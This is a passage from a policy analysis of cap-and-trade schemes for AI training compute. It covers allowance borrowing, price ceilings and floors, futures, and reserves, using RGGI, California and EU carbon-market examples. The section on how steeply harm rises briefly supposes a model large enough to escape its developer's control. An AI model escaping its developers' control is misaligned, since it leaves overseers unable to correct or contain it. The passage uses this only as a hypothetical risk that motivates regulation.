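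If all four developers borrowed two years' allowances, they could perform 24×10^27 operations in one year, three times the cap. At a ratio of 1.3, they would then owe 20.8×10^27, more than the 16×10^27 the regulator would issue over the next two years. The regulator would have to stop the whole industry's capped computing for more than two years or forgive some of the debt, and the developers would probably expect it to forgive the debt.

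Borrowers give up more effective compute when methods improve over time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the 4×10^27 operations that A borrows would have been worth 24×10^27 first-year operations (2×3 + 2×9) had A used them on time. The 1.2×10^27 that it owes from the fourth year would have been worth another 32×10^27. A therefore gives up about 14 units of effective compute for every unit it gains.

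| Yearly improvement in methods | Effective compute given up per unit gained, repaying one for one | The same, repaying 1.3 for one | Time until an ordinary allocation can match A's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33 months |
| 2-fold | 3 | 5.4 | 19 months |
| 3-fold | 6 | 14 | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 21 | 86 | 7 months |

A regulator that wanted only to limit total effective compute would favor lending, because each loan reduces that total. But lending is a problem because it lets a very large run happen sooner.

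### Whether the cost would deter a developer

With threefold yearly progress, a competitor could match A's run after a year. In the third year, the competitor's ordinary run would have three times the effective compute of A's run, while A would still be repaying its loan. A developer that expects the race to continue like this has little reason to borrow so much.

But A might believe that the first company to build a certain model will stay ahead for good, because the model speeds up its research or brings in customers and money that its competitors then lack. Suppose A values this lead at $500 billion, an invented figure. Repaying 5,200 allowances at $2 million each costs $10.4 billion, so the loan is worthwhile if it raises A's chance of getting the lead by just over two percentage points. Doubling the repayment ratio to 2.6 would raise the required increase to only about four points. A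 repayment ratio therefore does little to deter a developer that believes the prize is very large.

OpenAI's very large training run for GPT-4.5 didn't give it a lasting lead, which is some evidence against such leads. But GPT-4.5 couldn't take over much of OpenAI's research, and a future model might. In the fourth year, A would have 0.8×10^27 operations left after repaying its debt, and a competitor would have 2×10^27. A could keep up if its methods were 2.5 times as efficient, and developers' own methods already differ by much more than that. But it would have to discover those better methods while it had few allowances for experiments.

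How hard those years would be for A depends on what the cap covers. If it covered all computing, A would have to buy allowances even to run its new model for customers. A cap on training alone would let A sell access to the model and use it for research while it repaid the loan. Large loans are therefore much more attractive under a training cap such as Christoph's.

A's belief in a lasting lead can cause the run even if it is wrong. Its competitors might also borrow because they fear that A will, even if all four would prefer a market where nobody could borrow.

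### What repayment can't undo

If A borrows allowances to train a model that could help somebody build a weapon, repaying them by training fewer models later doesn't make that model any less dangerous. Repayment does work for carbon dioxide. A power company that emits an extra ton now and one fewer next year doesn't remove the first ton from the air, but the two tons do nearly the same harm, so avoiding one makes up for emitting the other.

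If a compute cap is meant to save energy, borrowing from future allowances is much like borrowing carbon allowances, and does little harm if the developer repays the loan. If the cap is meant to slow AI development, repayment helps somewhat, because a quiet period gives researchers time to study the developer's model, but the government wanted that time before the model existed. If the cap is meant to prevent a dangerous run, repayment does almost nothing to help.

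A model is in one way easier to undo than carbon emissions, because a regulator can order the developer to delete it, whereas removing carbon dioxide from the air is expensive. But deletion achieves little once the developer has published the model, thieves have copied it or other models have been trained on its output. The developer's staff would also remember which methods had worked.

### Collateral, suspension and small loans

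Collateral protects the cap if a borrower becomes insolvent. Developer A could deposit $10.4 billion, and if it failed, the regulator could use the money to buy 5,200 allowances from other developers and cancel them. The deposit would be too small if the price of allowances had risen, so the regulator would need to ask for more as the price rose. Fankhauser and Hepburn note that collateral adds costs and complexity. Even when collateral works, it only restores the total number of operations. It also favours the richest developers, who are the most likely to have enough chips for a very large run.

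Suspending the use of a model deals more directly with the advantage A hopes to gain. China's carbon market has a comparable penalty. ICAP reports that if a company still refuses to surrender allowances after a warning, the authorities can reduce its next allocation and may suspend its production. But if a compute regulator suspended models only after a default, A could already have used its model for a year or more.

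A stricter rule would prohibit a developer from using the model until it had repaid the loan. At a ratio of 1.3, A would need 2.6 years to repay from its own allocations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be about 17 times as efficient by then, and the model would have lost most of its commercial value. A could repay sooner by buying allowances, so the regulator might also set a minimum waiting time. The regulator would also have to ban A from using the model in its own research, which is harder to enforce than a ban on selling access. Neither ban would protect the public if somebody stole the model or A lost control of it.

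Small, short loans avoid most of these problems. If the regulator lends at most 5% of a year's allocation and deducts the repayment from the next year's, A can borrow 10^26 operations, about six days' work for its chips. That is enough to finish a run after a modest delay, but it raises A's largest possible run only from 2×10^27 to 2.1×10^27 operations. A owes just 100 allowances, worth $200 million, so it has much less reason to lobby for a looser cap.

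The regulator would have to stop A from renewing even a small loan indefinitely, perhaps by requiring a year without borrowing between loans. It would also have to issue each year's allowances after the surrender date for the previous year, or prohibit developers from using them to cover the previous year. Otherwise A could use the new allowances as a second loan, twenty times as large as the official one.

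## Price ceilings and price floors

Developers mostly want to borrow when allowances are scarce and expensive. A regulator can also limit the price directly, by selling extra allowances at a fixed price (a ceiling) or refusing to sell any below a fixed price (a floor). Developers don't have to repay allowances bought at the ceiling, so unlike borrowed allowances, these permanently raise the total amount of computing.

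### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A price ceiling makes a cap work more like a tax. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) sets out the standard way economists judge whether that is an improvement. A regulator that knew what it would cost companies to cut pollution could get the same result with a tax or a cap. A regulator that has to guess will make mistakes with both. Companies may cut too much or too little under a tax, while a cap gets them to cut the planned amount, but at a cost that may far exceed the benefit.

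Weitzman's rule compares two slopes. As companies avoid more tons, each further ton costs more to avoid and does less good. If the cost rises faster than the benefit falls, the regulator should fix the price. If the benefit falls faster, it should fix the quantity. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, a set of lecture slides, derives the formula behind the rule:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

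Δ is the expected gain from fixing the price instead of the quantity. C″ is how much the cost of avoiding one more ton rises with each ton avoided. B″ is the corresponding change in the benefit, a negative number. σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about costs, measured as the average squared error.

The power stations in the banking example pay $1 to avoid the first ton, $2 for the second and so on, so C″ is 1. The regulator aims for a cut of 40 tons because it expects avoiding the fortieth ton to cost $40 and bring $40 of benefit. But every ton might turn out to cost $10 more or $10 less, with equal chances, so σ² is 100. Under a tax of $40 a ton, the firms would avoid 30 tons if costs were high and 50 if they were low.

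| | Benefit falls by $0.25 a ton | Benefit falls by $3 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut if costs are high, or low | 32 or 48 tons | 37.5 or 42.5 tons |
| Cut under the tax | 30 or 50 tons | 30 or 50 tons |
| Cut under the cap | 40 tons | 40 tons |
| Loss from the tax, compared with the best cut | $2.50 | $112.50 |
| Loss from the cap, compared with the best cut | $40 | $12.50 |

The tax is better by $37.50 when the benefit falls slowly, and the cap is better by $100 when it falls fast. The formula gives the same two figures.

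Roberts and Spence (1976) showed in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* that a regulator can do better by combining a tax with a cap. The regulator issues licences to pollute, charges firms a fee for each ton beyond their licences and pays them for each licence they leave unused. The fee acts as a price ceiling and the payment as a floor. In the example with the slowly falling benefit, a ceiling of $42 and a floor of $38 would produce the best cut whether costs were high or low. With the fast-falling benefit, the right limits are $47.50 and $32.50. Real costs can take more than two values, so a regulator couldn't hit the best cut every time. But if it chooses the limits well, it can do at least as well as with a tax or a cap alone, because setting the limits equal amounts to a tax and setting them very far apart amounts to a cap.

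Carbon dioxide is the classic case for fixing the price. One year's emissions add little to the amount already in the air, so the last ton of the year does about as much harm as the first. Pizer (2002), in *Combining Price and Quantity Controls to Mitigate Global Climate Change*, estimated from a model of the world economy that the best tax would bring net benefits of $337 billion and the best cap $69 billion. The best cap with a price ceiling did slightly better than the tax. He also found that even a high ceiling made an overly strict cap much less wasteful.

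### Hard and soft ceilings in practice

Under a hard ceiling, the regulator sells as many allowances as companies want at the ceiling price. Under a soft ceiling, it sells only what is in a reserve, and the price can keep rising once the reserve is empty. In *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, Murray, Newell and Pizer (2009) proposed such a reserve as a compromise, because it limits how far emissions can exceed the cap. In *Soft and Hard Price Collars in a Cap-and-Trade System*, Fell, Burtraw and colleagues (2012) simulated reserves of different sizes and found that a modest one achieves most of the cost savings of a hard ceiling.

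California has both a soft and a hard price ceiling. According to CARB's *Cost Containment Information*, in 2026 the state sells allowances from its reserve in two tiers, at $65.31 and $83.92. If the reserve runs out, the state can sell companies whatever they still need at a hard ceiling of $102.52. All three prices rise by 5% a year plus inflation. Only companies that are short of allowances for that November's deadline can buy at the hard ceiling, so nobody can use it to stock up. A 2017 law requires the state to spend the proceeds from these sales on emissions cuts elsewhere that are at least as large as the emissions the sales allow.

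CARB's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025) lists 66.8 million allowances in the reserve's lower tier and 89.5 million in the upper one, together about half of the annual budget that California shares with Québec. But the market price is far below the price of either tier. It was $32.88 at the auction of 18 November 2026, according to the Québec Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026).

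The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in eleven eastern states, has only a soft ceiling. RGGI's *CO2 Allowance Auctions Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) illustrates it with a hypothetical auction of 100,000 allowances. The bids for these would set a price of $13.50, but a price above $13 triggers the release of up to 50,000 more allowances from a reserve. The states accept lower bids until the price falls to $13, which takes 48,000 of the reserve allowances. They therefore sell 48% more allowances to lower the price by about 4%.

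The real reserve contains 10% of a year's allowances, and the states refill it every January. Its trigger price rises by 7% a year and reached $18.22 in 2026. For a long time buyers rarely needed the reserve. RTO Insider's *RGGI Price Hits Record High, Jumps 40% over Last Auction* reports that a release of 3.9 million allowances in 2021 was only the third ever. More recently, buyers have emptied the reserve in the first auction of the year. Bacon's Rebellion's *March RGGI Carbon Tax Jumped 26% in One Year* (2026), written from an opponent's point of view, notes that they did so in March 2025, taking more than 8 million allowances.

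In March 2026 the states again sold reserve allowances, over 7.8 million on top of the usual 18.2 million, and the price was still $24.99 (RGGI, *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report*, 2026). In June the reserve was empty and the price was $35 (RGGI, *Auction 72 Market Monitor Report*, 2026). Virginia then joined with a small reserve of its own, which also sold out in September. The price in that auction was $37.65 (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*, 2026), more than twice the trigger price.

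In May, RGGI's *Market Activity Statement* (2026) estimated that companies and traders had about 60 million more allowances than they needed to cover emissions so far, so there was no physical shortage. Buyers were paying for allowances to use later because they expected the cap to tighten. A yearly reserve of about 10% can do little to counter a change in expectations about the next ten years.

The states have also struggled to leave the high price alone. According to the same statement, a long period of high auction prices might lead them to reconsider the rules. Caiazza, a critic of the scheme, reports in *RGGI Isn't Working, Can't Work As Configured, and Won't Work* (2026) that they found another 3.5 million allowances for the September auction and 2.2 million for the next one, from individual states' set-aside accounts. From 2027, under rules agreed before the price rose so far, the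 reserve will have two tiers. New York's environment and energy agencies, DEC and NYSERDA, give the tier prices as $19.50 and $29.25, with about 11.75 million allowances in each. Together the tiers equal a third of the 2027 cap. A compute regulator should expect similar pressure from richer companies to enlarge its reserve.

Prices in these markets have often been near the floor or the ceiling. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, predicted this for California from information available before its market opened. They found that emissions might be much higher or lower than expected, and that no politically acceptable price could change emissions enough to make up the difference. The market price was therefore very likely to be at the floor or the ceiling.

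Compute demand is even harder to predict. California's price ceiling is 3.7 times its floor. If the price in a compute market with the same ratio started midway between the two limits (in percentage terms) and tripled each year, it would reach the ceiling in seven or eight months.

### Buying a training run at the ceiling

Suppose the compute regulator sells unlimited allowances at $1 million each, half what developer A paid developer B in the earlier trade. A expected to earn $3 million from its next 10^24 operations, so it would keep buying allowances until the next one was worth only $1 million to it. If it bought 5,000, it would pay the regulator $5 billion for another 5×10^27 operations. It would also need about 3.5 billion hours of chip time, which would cost about $7 billion at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

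A could then put 7×10^27 operations into one model, including its own allocation. That is more than it could use after three years of saving, and it wouldn't need to bank, borrow or persuade a competitor to sell. Even under California's rule, which lets companies buy at the ceiling only to cover a shortage, A could train the model first and buy the allowances at the deadline, knowing in advance what it would pay. Restricting banking would therefore do very little to prevent a burst if the regulator also offered a hard ceiling at this price.

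A leading developer could afford the whole $12 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. At that rate it earns $5 billion in four weeks and $12 billion in less than ten. Chip rents can also change by nearly as much as the allowances would cost. In the spring of 2026, Semafor reported that the rent of an H100 had risen 63% in a month. The same increase on the $2 rent would add $4.4 billion to the cost of the run.

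The ceiling price needed to deter A depends on how much A hopes to gain. In the borrowing example, A valued a lasting lead over its competitors at $500 billion. If the large run raised its chance of getting that lead by ten percentage points, the run would be worth $50 billion to A. After paying for the chips, A could pay up to $8.6 million for each of the 5,000 allowances.

Once the market price reaches the ceiling, the cap no longer limits total compute, and the system works like a tax. Suppose an allowance sells for $2 million when the four developers together use the cap of 8×10^27 operations, and the price they will pay halves each time the total doubles. At a ceiling of $1 million, they use 16×10^27 operations and buy the extra 8,000 allowances from the regulator for $8 billion. If the regulator had issued half as many allowances, they would still use 16×10^27 operations but would buy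 12,000 extra allowances, so the size of the cap affects only how much they pay the government.

If better methods then made every operation three times as valuable, the developers would want 48×10^27 operations at the same ceiling. Their chips can perform only about 25×10^27 a year, so until they bought more chips, hardware rather than the allowance rules would limit their computing. With a ceiling of $20 million, the total would stay within the cap unless operations became ten times as valuable. A ceiling that high is an emergency measure, and the cap usually determines the total.

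A ceiling set in dollars per operation also becomes weaker as methods improve. If the $1 million ceiling rises by 7% a year, as RGGI's does, it is about $1.23 million in the fourth year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a fourth-year allowance provides as much effective compute as 27 first-year allowances, so the ceiling per unit of effective compute has fallen by 95%.

A soft ceiling limits the damage, but the size of the reserve matters a great deal. With a reserve of 10% of the cap, the regulator can add at most 0.8×10^27 operations in a year, however high the price goes. RGGI also bars any bidder, together with its associated companies, from buying more than 25% of the allowances in an auction. If the same limit applied to the compute reserve, A could buy only 0.2×10^27 operations directly from it. These figures assume that A buys no allowances from its competitors.

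| Ceiling | A's largest run (×10^27 operations) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Reserve of 10% of the cap, no buyer taking more than a quarter | 2.2 |
| Reserve of 10%, A buying all of it | 2.8 |
| Reserve of a third, like RGGI's from 2027 | 4.7 |
| Reserve of half, about the size of California's | 6 |
| Hard ceiling | Limited only by chips and money |

A reserve as large as California's would let A do a larger run than the burst. California built up its reserve over many years, and a compute regulator that let unsold reserve allowances accumulate would also end up with a large reserve. Under RGGI's rule, the reserve never exceeds its yearly size.

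The compute proposals are closer to having no price ceiling. Under the January version of *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), companies may trade allowances, but nobody can create new ones during the year. The paper mentions a tax on operations as a separate option.

It also cites a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin (2024) to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for their pollution. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, that comes to about $51,000 per 10^24 operations. A $1 million ceiling would therefore be about twenty times too high if pollution were the only harm, though a government that wanted to prevent dangerous models might find it much too low. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would treat data centres running on clean power unfairly, and a ceiling on the price of an operation would have the same fault.

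### How steeply the harm rises

The energy harm from computing is nearly the same for every operation, so Weitzman's rule favours setting a price over capping the quantity. The harm from AI models is harder to describe, and there are serious arguments for both approaches.

A model's abilities improve roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its training compute, so each further operation adds less than the one before. If developers exceed the cap of 8×10^27 operations by 5×10^27, the year's total effective compute grows as much as it would from about five months of progress in methods at a threefold yearly rate. Another 5×10^27 adds the equivalent of less than four months. For a government trying to slow AI development, the harm from extra operations therefore rises slowly, which favours a price.

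Harm could rise much more abruptly if, at a particular size, a model becomes able to escape its developer's control or help somebody build a weapon. Operations below that size would do little harm, but the few that took a model past it would do an enormous amount. If the regulator knew that size, it should fix the quantity by setting a per-run limit just below it.

But the regulator doesn't know where the threshold is, and this uncertainty makes the expected harm from each additional operation more even. Suppose that crossing the threshold would do $1 trillion of harm, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2×10^27 and 12×10^27 operations. Each additional 10^24 operations then has a one in 10,000 chance of crossing it, which adds $100 million of expected harm whether the run has reached 3×10^27 or 11×10^27. Since this amount is constant within the range, Weitzman's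 rule again favours a price.

However, it doesn't favour a low price. At $100 million an allowance, A would have to pay $500 billion for its extra 5×10^27 operations. The $1 million ceiling would be right only if the regulator saw a 1% chance of such a threshold in that range. Experts disagree about such probabilities by far more than a factor of ten. A regulator that sets the wrong price also finds out too late, because a developer that pays for the full 5×10^27 can pass the threshold in its first run. With a fixed quantity, the regulator could raise the limit in small steps and test the models at each one.

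Weitzman's formula also depends on how quickly the value of extra operations falls as developers get more of them. If it falls slowly, a small mistake in the price leads to a large mistake in the amount of computing. In the power station example, suppose the benefit of avoiding a ton falls by $0.50 with each ton avoided. If the cost of avoiding a ton rises by $1 with each ton, fixing the price is better by $25. If the cost rises by only $0.25, fixing the quantity is better by $200. Developers with plenty of ideas for using compute would probably buy many more allowances if the price were slightly lower, which is a reason to fix the quantity. But until a market exists, nobody can measure how many more they would buy.

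The best reason for a fixed quantity, though, is that the regulator's estimates of cost and harm may both be wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) examined a term that disappears from Weitzman's formula if the two errors are unrelated. If they are related, the advantage of a price falls by their covariance (a measure of how far they move together) divided by C″. In the example where the tax was better by $37.50, suppose avoiding a ton does $10 more good whenever it costs $10 more, and $10 less whenever it costs $10 less. The covariance is then 100, and the cap is better by $62.50.

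The profit from using compute and the danger of using it would probably rise and fall together. A discovery that makes large training runs far more capable makes each operation more profitable and probably more dangerous. Developers bid up the price of allowances until it hits the ceiling, and the regulator has to sell more allowances just after large runs have become riskier. Some price rises have harmless causes, such as a wave of demand for AI video. But a ceiling works automatically, so the regulator has no time to find out why the price rose before selling more allowances.

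A hard price ceiling therefore suits a cap meant to save energy but is poorly suited to one meant to prevent dangerous runs. A cap meant to slow development falls between the two. For that cap, a small reserve of allowances sold at a high price would ease an ordinary shortage, and setting the price wrong could add only a limited number of operations.

The choice gets harder when several countries have caps. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) considered governments that each regulate the same pollution and react to one another. He found that each should still follow the original rule, using its own costs and benefits, as long as their uncertainties are unrelated. For compute, those uncertainties would be closely related, because a new training method soon spreads between countries.

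If two countries accepted each other's allowances, developers would all buy at whichever ceiling was lower, so the more lenient government would in effect set the ceiling for both. In a joint auction, the higher floor can apply to everyone. California and Québec, for example, announce their floors in different currencies and use the higher one, according to CARB's *Auction Information*.

### What a floor would do

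A price floor keeps allowances from becoming nearly worthless when few people want them. California's February 2026 carbon auction settled at the minimum of $27.94 (E&E News, *Dismal California carbon auction sparks call for higher permit prices*). Even at that price, companies didn't buy all the allowances on offer (von Kaenel and Mulkern, 2026, *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction*). In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, a lack of buyers sent the price to zero.

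The price floor hasn't guaranteed the state a good income. Environmental Defense Fund's *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage* (2026) estimates that more than a year of auctions at or near the minimum price cost the state billions of dollars in revenue. But companies still pay something for each ton, and the regulator keeps the allowances they don't buy.

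In a compute market, a floor would matter when chips were scarcer than allowances. Suppose a chip shortage limits the four developers to 6×10^27 operations in a year when the regulator auctions allowances for 8×10^27. If allowances expired at the end of the year, their price would fall to almost nothing. With banking, a developer could buy the 2,000 spare allowances cheaply and keep them for a year when it had more chips. With a floor of $500,000 each, they would cost $1 billion. That might discourage casual saving, but a developer planning a very large run could easily pay it.

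Much then depends on what the regulator does with the unsold allowances. If it cancels them, the floor has tightened the cap to what developers could use anyway, and the spare operations can't be used later. If it offers them again when chips are plentiful, A can buy them for its burst, just as if it had banked them.

A floor of this kind works only if the regulator sells allowances. A regulator that gives them all away has nothing to withhold, and developers can trade them at any price. To maintain a floor, it would have to buy back unused allowances, as Roberts and Spence suggested. If it offered $500,000 each, A could collect $1.5 billion for the 3,000 it had planned to save. The payment would give ordinary savers a reason to hand in allowances early, but it would also make taxpayers pay companies to give up computing they might never have done.

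Better training methods could push the price in either direction. If developers could suddenly train equally good models with far fewer operations, they might need fewer allowances. The price floor would then keep some allowances off the market, which would offset part of the extra progress. Transformer describes how AI shares fell in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an efficient model and investors wondered whether companies would need so many chips.

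It also recalls the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who found that England burned more coal after engineers invented more efficient steam engines. If AI companies react in the same way, better methods will raise the price of allowances, and a floor will have no effect. The floor would need to triple each year to keep up with threefold annual progress. Starting at $500,000, it would reach $13.5 million in the fourth year. If the value of an operation hadn't risen as fast, hardly anybody would buy allowances, and the floor would become the strictest rule in the scheme.

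RGGI has tried a gentler version, in which most of its states withhold up to 10% of their allowances if the price falls below a trigger set above the minimum price. The minimum began at $2 in 2014 and rises by 2.5% a year. In RGGI's hypothetical example, an auction of 100,000 allowances would settle at $5.05, so the states withhold 36,000 and the price rises to $6. In 2027 the states will replace this reserve and the current minimum with a single minimum price of $9, which will rise by 7% a year. A compute regulator could use both a reserve and a minimum price, but a minimum price alone is easier for developers to understand and gives the same protection against a collapse in price.

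### Hedging the price with futures

Companies worried about a price rise can also protect themselves without holding extra allowances. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. Suppose A expects to need 1,000 more allowances next year and buys futures for that number at $2 million each. If the price rises to $5 million, the other side pays A the difference, $3 billion. A then pays $5 billion for the allowances, so its net cost is $2 billion.

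A ceiling of $2 million would have given A the same protection, but the regulator would have had to create allowances beyond the cap. Futures don't change the cap, and A still has a reason to economise because it can sell any unused allowance for $5 million.

CME Group's planned futures wouldn't do this, because they follow chip rents. Intercontinental Exchange and the start-up Architect have announced similar plans. Chip rents and allowance prices might rise together when demand for AI grows. But if the government tightened the cap, allowance prices would rise while chips stood idle and their rents fell. A developer that had bought chip futures as protection would then lose money on them just as its allowances became more expensive.

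The planned contracts are an imperfect hedge even against rents. Transformer and Semafor point out that the price data come mainly from smaller cloud companies, since the largest ones keep their contracts secret. Silicon Data, CME's partner, found that the performance of rented chips of the kind used in AI data centres can vary by up to 38%. A company's own costs may therefore rise while the published average stays the same.

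Futures on allowances would avoid some of these problems. An allowance always covers the same number of operations, and the regulator could publish the price of every trade in its register. RGGI allowances already have an independent futures market, where prices generally ranged from $26 to $28 in the weeks after the March 2026 auction, according to RGGI's *Secondary Market Report* (2026).

The example market, however, has only four companies that need allowances, and all of them would want protection against the same price rise. Outside investors would therefore have to take the other side of most contracts. They would want to be paid for the risk, and they might leave after one large loss. Buyers also run a risk, because if the price fell from $2 million to $500,000, A would have to find $1.5 billion in cash to cover its 1,000 contracts.

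A developer with a large bank of allowances could also use futures to profit from a shortage it had caused. If A had 3,000 banked allowances and futures for another 1,000, it could push up the price by refusing to sell any allowances, then collect on the futures. Transformer describes how the energy company Enron profited from an electricity shortage in California that its traders had helped to engineer. A limit on how many allowances one developer can hold would make this harder.

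Cash-settled contracts at least give A no extra allowances to train with. If the seller had to deliver allowances, futures would carry the same risk as A's private contracts to buy allowances from its competitors.

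## Reserves that adjust the supply of allowances

A price ceiling adds allowances when they become expensive. A market stability reserve instead adjusts the supply based on the number of unused allowances, cutting it when companies have saved a lot of them. It therefore seems like a natural way to address a developer's saving for a very large training run.

The EU has run the best-known reserve since 2019. The 2008 financial crisis had left companies with too many allowances, and the carbon price stayed around €5 a tonne for years (Aïd, Cannerozzi and Ferrari, 2026, *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve*). The EU held back 900 million allowances from its auctions between 2014 and 2016, and according to Chassagneux and colleagues these became the reserve's opening stock.

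### One year of the EU's reserve

Every year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation. It adds the allowances companies had saved by the end of 2012 to those they have received since, including some international credits, and subtracts their emissions. *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (European Commission, 2026) gives the latest count as 1,023,494,202. This count determines how many allowances governments auction over the following twelve months.

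| Allowances in circulation | Effect on auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The Commission withholds 24% of the count |
| 833 to 1,096 million | It withholds the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | It adds 100 million from the reserve |

The latest count falls in the second row, so the Commission will withhold about 190 million allowances from auction between September 2026 and August 2027, a twelfth of them each month. Without the second row, the amount withheld would jump from zero at a count of 832 million to 200 million at a count of 834 million.

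The Commission then cancels part of what it has withheld. The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2025 and took in about 270 million more during the year. On 1 January 2026 the Commission cancelled everything above 400 million. The European Parliament puts the total cancelled since 2023 at 3.2 billion allowances, which is nearly three times the market's emissions in 2025.

The process is slow. The Commission published the count for the end of 2025 in June 2026 and will withhold the last of the 190 million allowances in August 2027, twenty months after the date of the count.

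The result also depends heavily on what the Commission counts. Between 2012 and 2023, airlines used more allowances than the aviation sector received, but the official count leaves out the difference. The Commission now proposes to include it, which would lower the count by about 173 million. If it had done so this year, it would have withheld about 17 million allowances instead of 190 million.

### The 2026 revision

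In April 2026, with EU leaders worried about energy prices, the Commission proposed an indefinite halt to cancelling allowances. National governments wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then raise the threshold from 400 million to 800 million (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). The European Parliament's environment committee wanted to keep cancelling allowances, with a threshold of 650 million (oEnergetice.cz, *European Parliament committee wants to continue cancelling emissions allowances*, 2026).

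On 20 October the two sides settled on 700 million, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reports. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. The governments still had to adopt it formally, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*.

The reserve will hold about 647 million allowances by 1 January 2027. If the new threshold takes effect before then, the Commission would cancel none of them. Under the old threshold it would cancel 247 million, more than a fifth of a year's emissions.

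In July the Commission proposed a wider reform, described in ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). From 2028 the reserve would withhold 12% of a large surplus instead of 24%. If the count were between 300 and 400 million, the reserve would release only enough allowances to bring it up to 400 million. Below 300 million, it would release the full 100 million. From 2029 all the thresholds would fall by 4% a year to keep pace with the shrinking cap. The EU hopes to agree on the reform by the end of March 2027.

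In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) argue that the moving thresholds would make the reserve more responsive, but warn that withholding a smaller share and ending cancellation would make it worse at removing a surplus. They wrote in July, before lawmakers decided to keep cancellation. They also calculate that emissions in 2040 could be twice that year's cap if saved and additional allowances gradually entered the market, even if the reserve released none.

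Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) puts the current surplus at 1.9 billion allowances, or 1.7 years' emissions, including those in the reserve and other official accounts. It estimates that the July proposals could raise the surplus to 5.6 years' emissions by 2040 if companies cut emissions as planned. By comparison, the example market's bank of 12×10^27 operations is one and a half years' supply.

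### How cancellation changes the total

If a government closes a coal-fired power station in an ordinary emissions market, total emissions don't fall, because somebody else can use the station's allowances. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 Rules Temporarily Puncture Waterbed*, showed that a reserve with cancellation weakens this effect for a time. The unused allowances add to the number in circulation, so the regulator withholds more allowances and eventually cancels some of those it has withheld.

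Suppose closing the power station leaves 100 extra allowances in circulation. At a rate of 24%, the regulator withholds 24 more in the first year and 24% of the remaining 76 in the second. After three years, it has withheld about 56. Once the number in circulation falls below the upper threshold, the regulator stops withholding and companies can use the rest of the 100. A cut in emissions therefore lowers total emissions most if it comes early.

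Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), however, showed in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* that announcing a future fall in demand for allowances can raise total emissions. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper in future, so they save fewer now and emit more. The regulator then finds a smaller surplus and cancels fewer allowances.

The power stations from the banking example show both results. They receive 80 allowances this year and 38 next year. In this version, a regulator withholds and cancels 24% of any allowances they save, and a government can reduce their uncontrolled emissions by 20 tons in one of the two years by closing a plant.

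| | No closure | Closure this year | Closure next year, announced now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances saved | 22.7 | 34.3 | 11.6 |
| Allowances cancelled | 5.4 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Tons emitted over both years | 112.6 | 109.8 | 115.2 |

Closing the plant this year lowers the total by nearly 3 tons, but announcing now that it will close next year raises the total by about the same amount.

The reserve is meant to shrink the bank, but it also gives the firms a reason to save more. They would save 20 allowances without it and save 22.7 with it, because they expect the regulator to issue fewer allowances next year and the price to be higher.

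Companies and traders seem to look this far ahead. An analyst quoted by S&P Global said the market had largely priced in a lower withholding rate that wouldn't apply until 2028.

A compute market could produce both effects. Suppose developer D stops training for six months to work on safety and keeps its spare allowances, which cover 10^27 operations. With a fixed cap and unlimited banking, D or a buyer can use all of them later, so the pause only delays the computing. A reserve with cancellation would make part of the reduction permanent. But if the government announced that it would ban AI-run research in two years, developers would expect to need fewer allowances after the ban, so they would use more beforehand and the regulator would cancel fewer.

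### What an optimal reserve would look like

The EU chose its thresholds of 400 and 833 million after asking market participants what range had worked in practice. Aïd and colleagues tried to derive the best thresholds mathematically. In their model, the stock of allowances X changes like this:

change in X = −δX + random shocks + releases − withdrawals

Companies run the stock down at a rate δ, which is higher in a boom than in a recession. The regulator wants to keep the stock small, steady and close to a target, without intervening too much.

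The best policy is to do nothing while the stock stays within a certain band, and to release or withdraw just enough allowances to keep it from leaving the band. In principle the regulator needs one band for booms and another for recessions, but with numbers chosen to resemble the EU's market, the two were nearly the same. Using a single band for both changed the shortfall of allowances by less than 1.8% and the volume of intervention by less than 0.6%, and a simpler rule is easier to explain and predict. The calculated thresholds were of the same order of magnitude as the EU's.

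However, the model leaves out the behaviour behind the green paradox. Neither δ nor the size of the shocks depends on the regulator's policy, so companies don't change how much they save when they expect the regulator to act. The regulator in the model can also intervene at once, whereas the EU's reserve takes many months and can only change the number of new allowances.

The width of the band depends mainly on how volatile the stock is. In models of this kind, more volatility usually requires a wider band, because a narrow one would force the regulator to intervene constantly. Demand for compute is probably much more volatile than demand for coal power, so a compute regulator that set its band this way might let developers build up a very large bank of allowances before intervening.

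### A reserve in the example market

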